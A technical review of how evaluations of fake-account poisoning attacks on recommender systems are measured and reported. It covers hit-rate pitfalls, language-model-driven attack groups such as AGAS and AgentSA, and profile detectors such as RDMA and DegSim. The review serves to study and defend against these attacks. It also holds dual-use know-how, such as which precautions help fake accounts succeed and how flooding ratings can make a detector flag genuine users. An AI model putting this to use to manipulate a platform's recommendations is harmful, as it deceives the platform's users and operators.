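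NDCG often adds little to the hit rate when researchers compare attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, NDCG@10 is about 0.4 times HR@10 in almost every case, with or without an attack. That ratio corresponds to a typical hit at around fifth place. The stronger attacks put the target on more lists, but not in a higher position. Nguyen and colleagues also report Rec@$K$, the share of test users whose top $K$ includes an item they chose but the researchers held back from training. This measures how well the recommender still serves its users, not how well the attack worked.

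### Why a higher predicted rating may change nothing

Prediction shift can be the same whether an attack moves an item from 900th place to 150th or into the recommendations the user sees. Burke and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that a change in predicted rating may make little or no difference to a user if the item is still not among the few at the top. The starting rating also matters. Williams and colleagues noted that films in the small MovieLens dataset average 3.6 out of 5, so a shift of 1.4 would lift an average film to the top of the scale. A film with a predicted rating of 2 would rise only to 3.4, which is still below average.

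Gu and colleagues reported cases in which a larger prediction shift did not bring a much higher hit rate. On their books dataset, with a recommender that uses only ratings, a random attack shifted predictions by 0.649 and a segment attack by 0.630, but the segment attack's hit rate was nearly twice as high, at 189 per thousand users against 100. With one of the recommenders that also use reviews, a mixture of standard attacks produced 45 times the prediction shift of a segment attack, but the hit rates were almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.6 per thousand. Part of the reason is that fake profiles also change the scores of other items, which the target has to overtake to get onto a recommendation list.

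Hit rates do not suit recommenders that sort users into clusters and give everyone in a cluster the same list, because a tiny change in one score can add a whole cluster of users to the hit rate or remove it. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023), which studies such recommenders, instead divides the change in the target's rating by the largest change possible. By this measure, a rise from 2 to 3.5 on a five-point scale is half of what an attacker could achieve. This is a good way to measure how far an attack moves a model's predictions, but it does not measure how many people see the item.

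### The rate to expect by chance

MovieLens-100K, the small dataset of 943 users, has 1,682 films. If a system ignored everyone's tastes and drew ten films at random for each user, a given film would appear on

$$\frac{10}{1682}\approx 0.0059$$

of the lists, or about 6 per thousand. That is between five and six of the 943 users. Leaving out the films that each user has already rated, about 106 on average, raises the chance rate slightly, to around 6.3 per thousand for a film that hardly anyone has rated.

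The chance rate, the hit rate a film would have if lists were drawn at random, is also the average hit rate across all films under any recommender. Every list has ten places, so the films' hit rates must add up to ten. A recommender that lists popular films more often than average must list others less often, and an attack that gets its target onto more lists displaces other films.

Before an attack, unpopular films are therefore recommended much less often than chance would predict. Nguyen and colleagues report a no-attack rate of 1.8 per thousand for unpopular targets on MovieLens-100K, with matrix factorisation as the victim model. This is fewer than two of the 943 users and less than a third of the chance rate. Across all their datasets and victim models, the no-attack rate ranges from 0.2 to 2.4 per thousand. In the MovieLens-100K case, a random attack more than doubled the rate, to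 4.1 per thousand, but the target still appeared less often than in a random draw.

The chance rate is especially useful when a paper omits the hit rate before the attack. Gu and colleagues chose ten targets at random from each dataset and reported hit rates only after the attack. Their dataset of car products has 3,090 items, so the chance rate is 3.2 per thousand. On the two recommenders that use reviews, their own attack achieved 3.2 and 3.1 per thousand. An attack with no effect would give about the same result on average over many random targets. These ten may have started much lower and gained a good deal, but we can't tell without their hit rates before the attack.

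The chance rate also depends on how many items compete for the list. To save time, some evaluators rank each test item against a small sample of other items instead of the whole catalogue. With a sample of 100, the chance rate is 10/101, or 99 per thousand. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that such samples can severely inflate accuracy scores. If an item is in place $R$ in the full ranking of $N$ items, and the evaluator compares it with $S$ others drawn at random, the probability that it reaches the top $K$ is

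$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\frac{\binom{R-1}{i}\binom{N-R}{S-i}}{\binom{N-1}{S}}.$$

A film ranked 100th out of 1,682 would count as a hit more than 90% of the time, even though it would not appear in a user's top ten.

### Percentages and random error

With 943 test users, recommending the target to one more user raises the hit rate by 1.06 per thousand. That is a 59% increase if the rate without an attack is 1.8 per thousand, but the percentage increase is undefined if that rate is zero.

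The target's recommendation rate before an attack is often zero. *IndirectAD* (2025) presents an attack that links the target to a second item that is easier to promote, and measures how often the target appears in users' top twenty recommendations. Without an attack, all its rates for books and video games are zero. On the books data, with one of the three victim models and fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users, the attack reached 0.76% of test users, while an older attack reached 0.095%. These percentages are consistent with 1,050 test users, which would mean the attacks reached eight people and one person respectively. In that case, one more hit for the older attack would have halved the new attack's eightfold advantage.

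The same paper lists the no-attack rate twice, once for each size of attack, which gives an indication of random error. The two figures should agree, since neither involves fake accounts. On MovieLens-1M, a larger film dataset, they are 6.4% and 7.0% for one victim model. The rate after the larger attack is 6.7%, so the apparent gain of 0.3 percentage points is only half the difference between the two no-attack figures. For the other two victim models, the rate after the larger attack is higher than both no-attack figures.

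Training the victim model repeatedly reduces this kind of error. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) trained it 30 times and averaged the results because the model was unstable. Nguyen and colleagues used five runs and report a no-attack rate of 1.8 ± 0.2 per thousand. Among 943 users, that margin is about a fifth of one user. If they had used one target and all 943 users, five runs would have produced eight or nine hits in total, and a count that small normally has a margin of about ±1.2 per thousand. The narrower margin suggests either that they averaged over many targets or that the five runs produced very similar lists. They do not state how many targets or test users they used, so readers cannot tell which. If the runs were merely similar, the margin does not indicate how the attack would work on a different film.

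Differences between targets can be larger than differences between runs. The 2021 study drew ten films at random from MovieLens-100K. Without an attack, their recommendation rates averaged 2.5 per thousand, with a standard deviation of 3.3. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 0.1 to 4.9 per thousand, which excludes the true average for all films, 5.9. A few popular films fill a large share of recommendation lists, and a sample of ten can easily miss them all. The problem is greater in Huang's tests of the lone-account attack, which used five random targets per dataset.

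An average can also rise when most targets do not gain. In the 2021 study, random profiles equal to 0.5% of users raised the average hit rate of the ten films from 2.5 to 2.8 per thousand, but only four films gained. With profiles equal to 5% of users, all ten gained.

### Which items to promote

Researchers often test popular and unpopular targets separately, but they do not agree on what counts as unpopular. The 2021 study used films with fewer than six ratings on MovieLens-100K and fewer than ten on MovieLens-1M. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) sets the limit at three interactions. In *IndirectAD*, tail items are the less popular half of the catalogue, though its default targets are between the 75th and 95th percentiles of popularity. Nguyen and colleagues give no cut-off. An attack may affect an item with three ratings very differently from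 one just below the median, so results for "unpopular" items may not be comparable across papers.

Popular targets have a lower maximum hit rate because users who have already chosen the target cannot count as hits. Nearly half of the users in MovieLens-100K have rated *Toy Story*, so its hit rate cannot exceed 52% if all 943 are test users. An attack on such a film also starts from a higher rate, which leaves less room to improve.

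Mixing popular and obscure targets also makes the average hit rate hard to interpret. Studies usually calculate a hit rate for each target and take the plain average, as in *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021). If nine obscure targets start at zero and one popular target starts at 50 per thousand, the average is 5 per thousand, although no target has that rate. An attack could double this average by helping only the popular item or only the obscure ones.

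### Lam and Riedl's experiment

Lam and Riedl ran into most of these problems in 2004. They used 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 MovieLens users, and promoted or demoted 22 films at once. They chose varied films, from a future release with no ratings to a film with 2,654. They tested user-based and item-based filtering with random and average profiles, and with 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts. Counting push and nuke attacks separately, they ran 24 experiments.

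In a log of 137,991 MovieLens searches for recommendations, the median search ended within the first forty films, so the study measured how many of the 22 targets appeared in each user's top forty. Before any attack, the average was 0.57 under user-based filtering and 0.24 under item-based filtering. Chance would give 22 × 40/3,404, or 0.26, so the item-based system started at about the chance rate and the user-based system at roughly twice that.

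Lam and Riedl published their results as percentage changes. The table converts the results for push attacks into the average number of target films in each user's top forty.

| Algorithm and profiles | No attack | 25 accounts | 50 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based, random | 0.57 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| User-based, average | 0.57 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| Item-based, random | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
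| Item-based, average | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The largest increase under user-based filtering was 1,918%, which brought the average to about 11.5 target films per list and put more than half of the 22 targets in the typical user's top forty. Under item-based filtering the largest increase was 229%, which amounted to about 0.8 target films per list. Lam and Riedl commented that this effect was large in relative terms but perhaps not substantial enough "to be worthwhile for an attacker".

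On average, the attack put each of the 22 films in the top-forty recommendations of about 190 more of the 7,463 users when the system was item-based, and about 3,700 more when it was user-based. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what each extra viewer is worth. A seller with one expensive product might be satisfied with 190, especially if accounts were cheap.

All these profiles were independent, with no joint plan. In the user-based result, a hundred of them already achieved more than half of the maximum occupancy of 22, so even a perfectly planned group of the same size could not have doubled it. Measuring what planning adds requires a test in which independent profiles score further below the maximum.

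The item-based results also show that prediction shift can be very misleading. As the number of average profiles grew from 25 to 100, the shift rose from 0.36 to 0.47 points, but occupancy fell from 0.62 to 0.52. A hundred random profiles moved predictions by only 0.07 points, yet achieved the highest occupancy of any item-based push attack. Lam and Riedl recommended that operators whose systems mainly produce lists should judge attacks by their effect on those lists.

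Under user-based filtering, 100 average profiles improved occupancy more for less popular films. The number of ratings a film already had accounted for 87% of the variation in this gain, so a different set of 22 films could have changed the user-based result considerably. Under item-based filtering, the gain had no such relationship with popularity.

Few of the targets were on people's lists before the attack, so nuke attacks could remove only a few. A hundred average profiles reduced occupancy by 75% under user-based filtering, or 0.43 films per list, and by a similar 71% under item-based filtering, but that was only 0.17 films per list.

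### What to report about a gain

The 2021 study also tested an attack on a music recommender with 701 listeners and 1,594 artists, using about 35 fake accounts, or 5% of the number of listeners. Its results are unusually complete and show why an evaluator should state all of the following figures, where numbers of users are in brackets.

| | Random targets | Unpopular targets |
|---|---|---|
| No-attack rate, per thousand | 2.4 (1.7 users) | 0.3 (0.2 users) |
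| Chance rate, per thousand | 6.3 (4.4 users) | 6.3 (4.4 users) |
| Rate after the attack, per thousand | 24.3 (17.0 users) | 16.1 (11.3 users) |
| Absolute gain, per thousand | 21.9 (15.4 users) | 15.8 (11.1 users) |
| Rate after the attack divided by no-attack rate | 10 | 54 |
| Number of targets | 10 | 10 |
| Popularity of targets | Any | 10 or 11 ratings |

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* emphasises the ratios and describes the increase for unpopular targets as much more significant. But random targets each gained about four more listeners than unpopular ones did. The ratio of 54 is also very uncertain because the no-attack rate of 0.3 is rounded. The unrounded rate could be between 0.25 and 0.35, which would put the ratio between 46 and 64.

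The researchers suggest that unpopular items gain more because fewer related items compete with them for places. Their MovieLens-100K results fit this explanation better, because the unpopular films also gained more in absolute terms, rising from 0 to 20.6 per thousand while the random films rose from 2.5 to 15.1. But there were ten targets of each kind, and results differed so much between targets that even this gap could be due to the choice of films.

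When an evaluator compares a group with independent profiles, the no-attack rate cancels out if they subtract one hit rate from the other, but not if they divide one gain by the other. For example, if a target starts at 1.8 per thousand, and independent profiles raise it to 4 and a group to 8, the group's hit rate is twice as high but its gain is 2.8 times as large. The difference between the two hit rates is 4 per thousand, or fewer than four people out of 943.

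## How much coordination adds to the target's ranking

The main evidence that planning fake accounts together raises an item's ranking comes from Nguyen and colleagues' tests of AGAS. On MovieLens-100K, with matrix factorisation as the victim model, AGAS put unpopular films in the top ten of 40.0 users per thousand, compared with 13.6 for the best earlier attack. If the test covered all 943 users, the difference is about 25 people. But the attacks differed in more than coordination, so it is hard to judge how much coordination contributed without knowing the other differences.

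### What both sides must have in common

A fair test gives the coordinated group and the independent profiles the same number of accounts and the same number of actions per account. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) varied these two numbers separately for an attack that makes recommendations less fair instead of promoting an item. On data from the music service Last.fm, the attack worked best with a medium number of accounts, 20, and with 300 actions per account. Since a larger budget is not always better, a group that beats independent profiles at one budget may lose to them at another. Evaluators should compare the two at several budgets, and also compare the best result each can achieve without exceeding a given budget.

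In a fair comparison, group and single-profile attacks must promote the same items to the same users, because the choice of items and users can affect the results. Gu and colleagues found that AgentSA's hit rate was much higher for targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue than for random targets. The fifth of users with the shortest histories also tended to see the target more often than users in general.

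A fair comparison of coordinated and single-profile attacks requires the victim recommender to learn from the fake data in the same way in both cases. MultiAttack, the attack on social recommenders in *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations*, reduced recommendation quality on Last.fm data by 24% when the recommender kept its existing parameters. Against a recommender that trained on the fake data, the loss was 4%. Both figures are for NDCG@10, measured on items that users really chose. The two recommenders had different designs, so retraining may explain only part of the gap.

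Knowledge, feedback and the language model are harder to equalise because many attacks are designed around them. The table compares the AGAS experiment with all seven conditions.

| Condition | In the main AGAS comparison |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Equal |
| Actions | Same upper limit for the language-model attacks, unstated for the others |
| Knowledge | From almost none (random) to the victim's parameters (PGA) |
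| Feedback | None for some rivals, recommendation lists for AGAS |
| Language model | Not named |
| Targets | Same set for every attack |
| Retraining | Same procedure for every attack |

Attacks with the same upper limit on actions may not use the same number of actions. AgentSA lets each persona decide how many items to rate, and AGAS leaves some of its accounts idle, so the totals could differ in either direction.

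AGAS may also rely on richer feedback than a real platform would provide. Its Coordinator uses the target's rank in the lists recommended to its own accounts. An unpopular film starts on about 2 in 1,000 top-ten lists, so 28 accounts that each see ten films would almost never find it there. Tracking a film from 900th place to 150th requires lists hundreds of items long. Nguyen and colleagues do not state how long their lists were. If the lists were short, the attacker could not usefully track the target's rank in the early rounds.

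### AGAS against earlier attacks

Nguyen and colleagues used six datasets: MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M, Tag Genome 2021 (also from MovieLens), Netflix, the Chinese film site Douban, and Amazon reviews. They combined these with victim models to make twenty test settings for unpopular targets. Ten settings use matrix factorisation (MF) or one of three neural-network relatives (NeuMF, GMF and NCF), and the other ten use a graph model such as LightGCN. Each setting includes seven rival attacks, and every figure is an average of five runs.

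AGAS came first in all twenty settings. The table gives hit rates per thousand for two of the ten non-graph settings, those with the highest and lowest AGAS results.

| Attack | How the attacker chose the profiles | MovieLens-100K, MF | Genome 2021, GMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Random | Independently | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Bandwagon | Independently | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| AUSH | Independently | 10.6 | 1.9 |
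| PGA | Jointly | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| AgentSA | Almost independently | 12.7 | 2.9 |
| PoisonRec | Jointly | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| AgentAttack | Jointly | 13.6 | 2.7 |
| AGAS | Jointly, in rounds | 40.0 | 8.2 |

AGAS multiplied the no-attack rate by about 41 on Genome 2021 and by 22 on MovieLens-100K. But it added only 8.0 per thousand to the rate on Genome 2021, compared with 38.2 on MovieLens-100K. The multiple is larger on Genome 2021 because the starting rate was very low, so low that rounding alone could put the multiple anywhere between 33 and 55.

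Joint planning made little difference among the attacks compared with AGAS. AgentSA, whose accounts are almost independent, beat PGA in nine of the ten non-graph settings and PoisonRec in eight. Against AgentAttack it won four and lost six, mostly by small margins. If choosing profiles jointly were enough to triple a hit rate, at least one of these three joint attacks should have beaten AgentSA by a wide margin. AGAS's large lead therefore comes from something the earlier joint attacks lacked, which could be the changing roles, the feedback during the attack, the way the language model picks items, or some combination.

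PGA's result is also odd because PGA is a white-box attack, yet AGAS did more than three times as well working from recommendation lists. With the same accounts and actions, an ideal attacker with full knowledge could always do at least as well as one with less. Unless AGAS had more actions, PGA's profiles must have been far from the best available set. Its low score therefore doesn't show how much a jointly optimised attack could achieve at most.

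The reported margins for AGAS are narrow, at ±0.2 per thousand on MovieLens-100K and ±0.1 in most other settings, compared with ±0.7 for AgentAttack on MovieLens-100K. One would expect wider margins for AGAS, because language models make hundreds of choices in each attack. The margins measure variation between runs, so how much the advantage varies from one film to another is unknown.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested popular and moderately popular targets on three victim models, GMF, LightGCN and XSimGCL. AGAS again performed best, followed most closely by AgentAttack and AgentSA.

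### Checking the published improvements

Nguyen and colleagues list AGAS's percentage improvement, apparently over the best rival, below the hit rates. The figures for the ten non-graph settings are easy to recompute.

| Setting | Best rival | AGAS | Printed improvement | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, MF | AgentAttack, 13.6 | 40.0 | 187.8% | 194.1% |
| MovieLens-100K, NeuMF | AgentSA, 12.5 | 35.0 | 186.9% | 180.0% |
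| MovieLens-1M, GMF | AgentAttack, 8.8 | 22.6 | 162.8% | 156.8% |
| MovieLens-1M, NCF | AgentSA, 7.2 | 17.6 | 155.1% | 144.4% |
| Amazon, MF | PoisonRec, 5.8 | 16.1 | 177.6% | 177.6% |
| Amazon, NCF | AgentAttack, 5.2 | 15.0 | 172.7% | 188.5% |
| Genome 2021, GMF | AgentSA, 2.9 | 8.2 | 192.9% | 182.8% |
| Genome 2021, NeuMF | AgentAttack, 4.5 | 11.5 | 161.4% | 155.6% |
| Netflix, MF | AgentSA, 6.3 | 18.2 | 198.4% | 188.9% |
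| Netflix, NeuMF | AgentAttack, 6.9 | 19.6 | 192.5% | 184.1% |

Only one of the ten figures is right. Seven are too high and two are too low, and rounding of the hit rates cannot explain any of the nine errors. Three of the nine would be correct if the comparison were with a weaker rival: PGA for NeuMF on MovieLens-100K, PGA for GMF on Genome 2021, and AgentAttack for MF on Netflix.

These mistakes barely affect the comparison, since AGAS's hit rate is still 2.4 to 2.9 times the best rival's. But they suggest that nobody recalculated the percentages after the hit rates last changed, so other figures in the paper are worth checking against one another.

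### With the same language model on every side

In a separate experiment that bears more directly on coordination, Nguyen and colleagues ran AgentSA, AgentAttack and AGAS with each of six language models. The models ranged from the small Gemma 2 2B to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025. The hit rates are again per thousand.

| Language model | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS | AGAS's lead over the better rival |
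|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 41.5 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5 | 33.8 | 40.6 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 39.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.6 | 31.2 | 37.0 | 19% |
| Phi-4 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17.8 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 20% |

AGAS still has the highest hit rate in every row, and the margins of error do not overlap. But its lead has shrunk from around threefold to less than a fifth in most rows. This is because its rivals' hit rates are far higher than before, while AGAS's results with the stronger models are close to its 40.0 in the main experiment.

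The choice of language model also matters more than the choice of attack. Replacing Gemma with Claude Opus 4.5 adds 16.6 per thousand to AgentSA's hit rate, while replacing AgentSA with AGAS adds between 4.6 and 7.1. AgentSA with GPT-5.1 beats AGAS with Phi-4. If the group in a comparison has a better language model than the independent accounts, the model's contribution could easily be mistaken for that of coordination.

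Weaker language models probably don't explain the rivals' poor showing in the main experiment by themselves. AgentSA reaches 17.8 per thousand with the smallest model in the language-model comparison, but never exceeds 14.2 in any of the main experiment's twenty settings. The two experiments more likely differ in dataset, victim, targets or number of accounts. Nguyen and colleagues don't name the dataset or the victim for the language-model comparison, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The ratio of NDCG to hit rate weakly suggests a different setting, since it is 0.42 for AGAS with every model here and between 0.39 and 0.41 in the ten non-graph settings.

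If the targets were popular films, they would have started with a higher hit rate, and AGAS's 18% lead in hit rate would understate its lead in the gain from the attack. Assuming that all six models attacked the same targets and victim, the no-attack rate was probably no higher than 17.8 per thousand, the lowest figure in the table, because a push attack should not make its target less visible. From a starting rate of 17.8, AGAS with Claude Opus 4.5 gained 23.7 per thousand and AgentAttack gained 17.4, a lead of 36%. On these assumptions, AGAS's true lead in gain is between 18% and 36%, far below the threefold difference on MovieLens-100K.

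AgentSA is a better comparison than AgentAttack for estimating the value of coordination, because its accounts are almost independent. AGAS's hit rate is between 18% and 26% higher than AgentSA's, depending on the model. Even this gap probably overstates what joint planning adds, since AGAS also uses feedback and real users' histories, and AgentSA uses neither. More computation is unlikely to explain AGAS's advantage, because AGAS needed tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to get a target into the top ten, while AgentAttack needed millions.

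### Removing parts of AGAS

In an ablation study, Nguyen and colleagues removed the Coordinator, the accounts' memory and the feedback signals in turn, using language models of different sizes. The losses were greatest with Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that a model with little capacity for reasoning may depend more on coordination, stored memory and explicit feedback. The comparison with AgentSA also supports this, since AGAS's lead is 26% with Gemma and at most 21% with any other model.

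Removing the Coordinator comes closest to testing coordination, but the Coordinator does several jobs, and the paper does not explain how accounts choose their roles without it. If every account promoted the target from the first round, the test would compare a group with varied roles to a group with a single role. The test would come close to isolating the effect of joint decisions if each account picked its own role from the same feedback.

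Another set of tests removed the Coordinator's eight strategies one at a time. As expected, removing the step that finds bridge items weakened the attack more on the graph models LightGCN and LightCCF than on NeuMF.

The largest losses came from removing the main push or any of three precautions: slowing down when the platform seems to be ignoring ratings, retiring suspicious accounts, and swapping in rested ones. The attack obviously needs the main push, but it is less clear why the precautions should raise the hit rate when the victim trains on all the accumulated fake data and no detector removes accounts first.

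Perhaps the precautions make the profiles more varied by steering the group away from accounts that overlap heavily with others. Alternatively, the simulated platform may reject some ratings during the attack, so a cautious group gets more of them into the final data. AGAS counts dropped actions, but Nguyen and colleagues do not describe the rule that drops them. If such a rule affected AGAS's final data, a fair comparison would have to apply it to the rival methods too.

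### More accounts, and the effect on everyone else

Planning could help by stopping accounts from duplicating one another's work. If so, its advantage should grow with the number of accounts, because independent accounts would duplicate more of each other's work. *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* reports some evidence of this. On its Last.fm data, with 1,892 users, random profiles and an adapted version of PoisonRec did hardly any further damage once the attacker had added 25 accounts.

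Nguyen and colleagues varied the budget from 0.5% to 3% of users, or from about 5 to 28 accounts on MovieLens-100K. AGAS's gains remained steady across this range but were smaller on Amazon, where the researchers concluded that an attack needs more pressure. They do not state which budget they used for their main results. Determining whether planning prevents duplication would require comparing AGAS with matched independent accounts at each budget, because a curve for AGAS alone does not show the difference.

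AGAS also did less harm to ordinary recommendations than the other attacks. On three victims, the share of users whose top ten included an item they had really chosen stayed closest to the no-attack level under AGAS. When the target appears on 40 of every thousand top-ten lists, it fills only 0.4% of the available places, so any larger loss of quality has to come from the fake profiles' effect on the ranking of other items.

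The language-model comparison includes a similar measure for the top fifty, Rec@50, which ranges from 41 to 95 per thousand and is always between 2.2 and 2.5 times the target's hit rate. Taken literally, this would mean that the recommender serves everybody else better when an attack promotes its target more successfully. The figures would make more sense if they recorded how often the target itself reached the top fifty, but Nguyen and colleagues define Rec@50 by users' own choices. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, Rec@50 is poor evidence that AGAS leaves ordinary recommendations intact.

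### AgentSA's own results

Gu and colleagues' experiments show how much a language model can add with almost no coordination. The table covers ten random targets per dataset at a 5% budget. Each cell gives AgentSA's hit rate per thousand, then that of the best competing attack. The competing attacks are the standard recipes and close variants, with machine-written reviews in some of the tests on recommenders that use reviews.

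| Victim | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF (ratings only) | 189.1 / 188.6 | 61.8 / 32.0 | 93.4 / 116.0 |
| NeuNMF (ratings only) | 54.8 / 43.8 | 22.5 / 14.2 | 188.5 / 157.5 |
| Reviews added early in the model | 11.2 / 7.4 | 3.2 / 2.8 | 26.9 / 23.2 |
| Reviews added late in the model | 6.3 / 5.7 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 21.0 / 20.5 |

AgentSA led in ten of the twelve cases, with a median lead of 15% across all twelve. It lost clearly to the segment attack on pet supplies with NMF, and narrowly to a variant of the average attack on car products. On books with NMF, it beat the segment attack by only 0.5 per thousand. The segment attack was also weaker than it could have been, because Gu and colleagues lacked the data to find a suitable audience and used bestsellers as the selected items instead.

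These results also help check whether Nguyen and colleagues tested a weak version of AgentSA. In their ten non-graph settings, its hit rate is 2.7 to 4.7 times that of the random recipe. In tests by Gu and colleagues, who designed AgentSA, the median ratio is only 1.4. AgentSA therefore did better relative to random profiles in Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment than in most of Gu and colleagues' tests. The datasets and victims differ, so this does not prove that Nguyen and colleagues tuned the rival attacks well, but it gives no sign that they weakened them.

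The cleanest available measurement of coordination is still Gu and colleagues' test of AgentSA without its diversity step. On books, removing the step lowered the hit rate from 11.2 to 10.8 per thousand with one review-based recommender and raised it from 6.3 to 6.6 with the other. Each change amounts to about one person among 3,441 users. Giving the accounts random personas instead of ones suited to the target reduced the rates to 7.8 and 4.4. For this attack, the fit between each account and the target affected the hit rate far more than variety among the accounts did.

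### An experiment that would isolate coordination

None of these studies compares the same accounts with and without joint decisions. *Multi-agent Attacks* reports that MultiAttack was weaker without its multi-agent design, but that version chose items and friends at random, so it lost the learned choices along with the cooperation. The agents also do not represent separate accounts, because they divide the work within each profile, with two choosing friends and one choosing items. Merging the two friend-choosing agents into one made almost no difference, and the attack reduced NDCG@10 on Last.fm by 24% in both cases.

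The shilling groups that Wang, Wu and colleagues described in 2012 would make a simpler test of coordination. *Towards a Tricksy Group Shilling Attack Model against Recommender Systems* reports a "large negative effect" on recommenders in tests with MovieLens data, but only a comparison with otherwise identical ungrouped profiles would show how much the grouping rule contributed.

The natural comparison for AGAS is with accounts that have the same language model, instructions, real-user data and budget, but each choose their role based on their own recommendation lists.

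If all the accounts act on one copy of the recommender, each account's lists reflect the others' ratings, so the profiles are not independent even without a Coordinator. An offline experiment can avoid this by giving each account its own copy and combining the finished profiles. With 28 accounts and 18 rounds, this takes 504 updates of the recommender instead of 18, which is manageable on a dataset as small as MovieLens-100K. Each account also needs a way to read the target's rank from its own copy after promoting it. Otherwise, the coordinated group will have better feedback as well as a joint plan.

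A shorter test needs no new attack. An evaluator runs AGAS 28 times on the same target and builds a mixed set, taking the first account from the first run, the second from the second run, and so on. Each profile in the mixed set is as well made as those in a real AGAS group, but the 28 were not planned as a group. If the mixed set promotes the target as well as the intact groups do, the particular combination of profiles adds nothing, and AGAS's advantage lies in the individual profiles. At 24 minutes a run, this takes about 11 hours per target. Only the longer experiment can show whether the Coordinator helped make each profile better.

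Either test needs more targets than these studies usually report. If the benefit of coordination varies between targets with a standard deviation of 10 per thousand, ten targets would give a margin of error of about ±7 per thousand. That is too wide to detect a lead of 6 per thousand, such as AGAS's over AgentAttack with Claude Opus 4.5. Fifty targets would reduce the margin to about ±3.

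## How detectors look for fake profiles and fake groups

Fake profiles change recommendations only if the platform trains its recommender on their ratings. A detector tries to find the fake accounts, or just the suspicious ratings, so that the platform can remove them first. Some detectors examine one account at a time, others compare accounts, and a few examine the target item instead. Planning can make the members of a group less alike, but they all still have to help the same item, so how well a plan hides them depends on what the platform checks.

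### Single profiles

The earliest detection algorithm, according to *Detection of Abnormal Item Based on Time Intervals for Recommender Systems*, came from Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir, who published it in 2005. It calculates two numbers for each account. Rating Deviation from Mean Agreement, or RDMA, measures how far the account's ratings are from each item's average:

$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{NR_i}$$

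Here $N_u$ is the number of items that user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is the average rating of item $i$, and $NR_i$ is the number of ratings that item has received. Dividing by $NR_i$ gives more weight to disagreements about items that few people have rated. A fake account that gives the top rating to an obscure, unpopular item should therefore score high.

Suppose that ten readers, including Ben, have each given the target book 2 out of 5. Ben has also given 5 to a bestseller that averages 4.2 over 400 ratings, and 3 to another book that averages 3.5 over 100. A fake account gives those two books 3 and 4, and the target 5. The target's average is now 2.27 over 11 ratings, and the fake account's RDMA is

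$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1.2}{400}+\frac{0.5}{100}+\frac{2.73}{11}\right)=0.085.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the target book. The table compares the fake account with Ben, first with one fake account and then with fifty, assuming the other two books' averages and counts stay the same.

| | RDMA of a fake account | RDMA of Ben |
|---|---|---|
| One fake account | 0.085 | 0.011 |
| Fifty fake accounts | 0.005 | 0.016 |

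Fifty fake ratings raise the target's average to 4.5, so the fake accounts now agree with the consensus and Ben does not. A detector that flags high RDMA would remove Ben first. This attack requires only enough accounts and an item with few genuine ratings, and the accounts don't need to coordinate. A platform could avoid this problem by using only ratings from before the suspected attack to calculate the averages.

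RDMA is also an average over the whole profile, so fillers dilute it. If the single fake account rated 97 more books like the second one, its RDMA would fall from 0.085 to 0.007. But a long profile can itself be suspicious. Sundar and colleagues note that attack profiles usually contain many more ratings than ordinary ones, and list a measure called length variance that compares each profile's length with the average.

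Some measures are designed to detect one type of attack. Researchers introduced them because general measures flagged too many real people with extreme tastes. For an average attack, the detector checks whether the filler items' ratings are unusually close to a mean rating. For a segment attack, it measures the gap between the ratings of the apparent targets and those of the filler items. For a random attack, it checks for a low correlation between the account's ratings and the items' average ratings. Most systems feed several measures into a classifier trained on labelled examples of real and fake accounts, but platforms rarely have such labels.

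The second number in Chirita and colleagues' algorithm is Degree of Similarity with Top Neighbours, or DegSim. It is the average correlation between an account and the $k$ accounts most similar to it:

$$\text{DegSim}_u=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in\text{top}_k(u)}\text{sim}(u,v)$$

In the bookshop example from the first section, the fake account's two nearest neighbours are Nora, with a similarity of 1.00, and Ben, with 0.95. With $k=2$, the fake account's DegSim is 0.97. Nora's is also 0.97, because her nearest neighbours are the fake account and Ben. Dan, a real reader with less typical tastes, has a DegSim of 0.69.

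Researchers disagree about whether a high or a low DegSim is suspicious. Sundar and colleagues list similarity to a large number of neighbours as a trait of most attack profiles. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, expect fake profiles to have very low DegSim, because an attacker who picks fillers at random will not match any real person's tastes. Both can be right, depending on the attack. A few accounts with random fillers have low DegSim, but if an attacker adds more than $k$ accounts with nearly identical ratings, each one's nearest neighbours can all be other fakes, and DegSim approaches 1. A threshold that suits one attack may therefore miss the fake accounts in another.

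Zhou and colleagues' detector, RD-TIA, starts with accounts that have high RDMA and low DegSim, then looks for items that unusually many of these suspects gave the highest or lowest rating. For example, if 80% of the suspects gave one film the top score, the detector treats that film as a target. It then clears suspects who did not give a target that extreme rating. This step needs several accounts with a common target, so it does not work against a lone account. Zhou and colleagues call bandwagon and segment attacks "group attacks", but the profiles in these attacks are normally independent, so their results for these attacks are not evidence about coordination.

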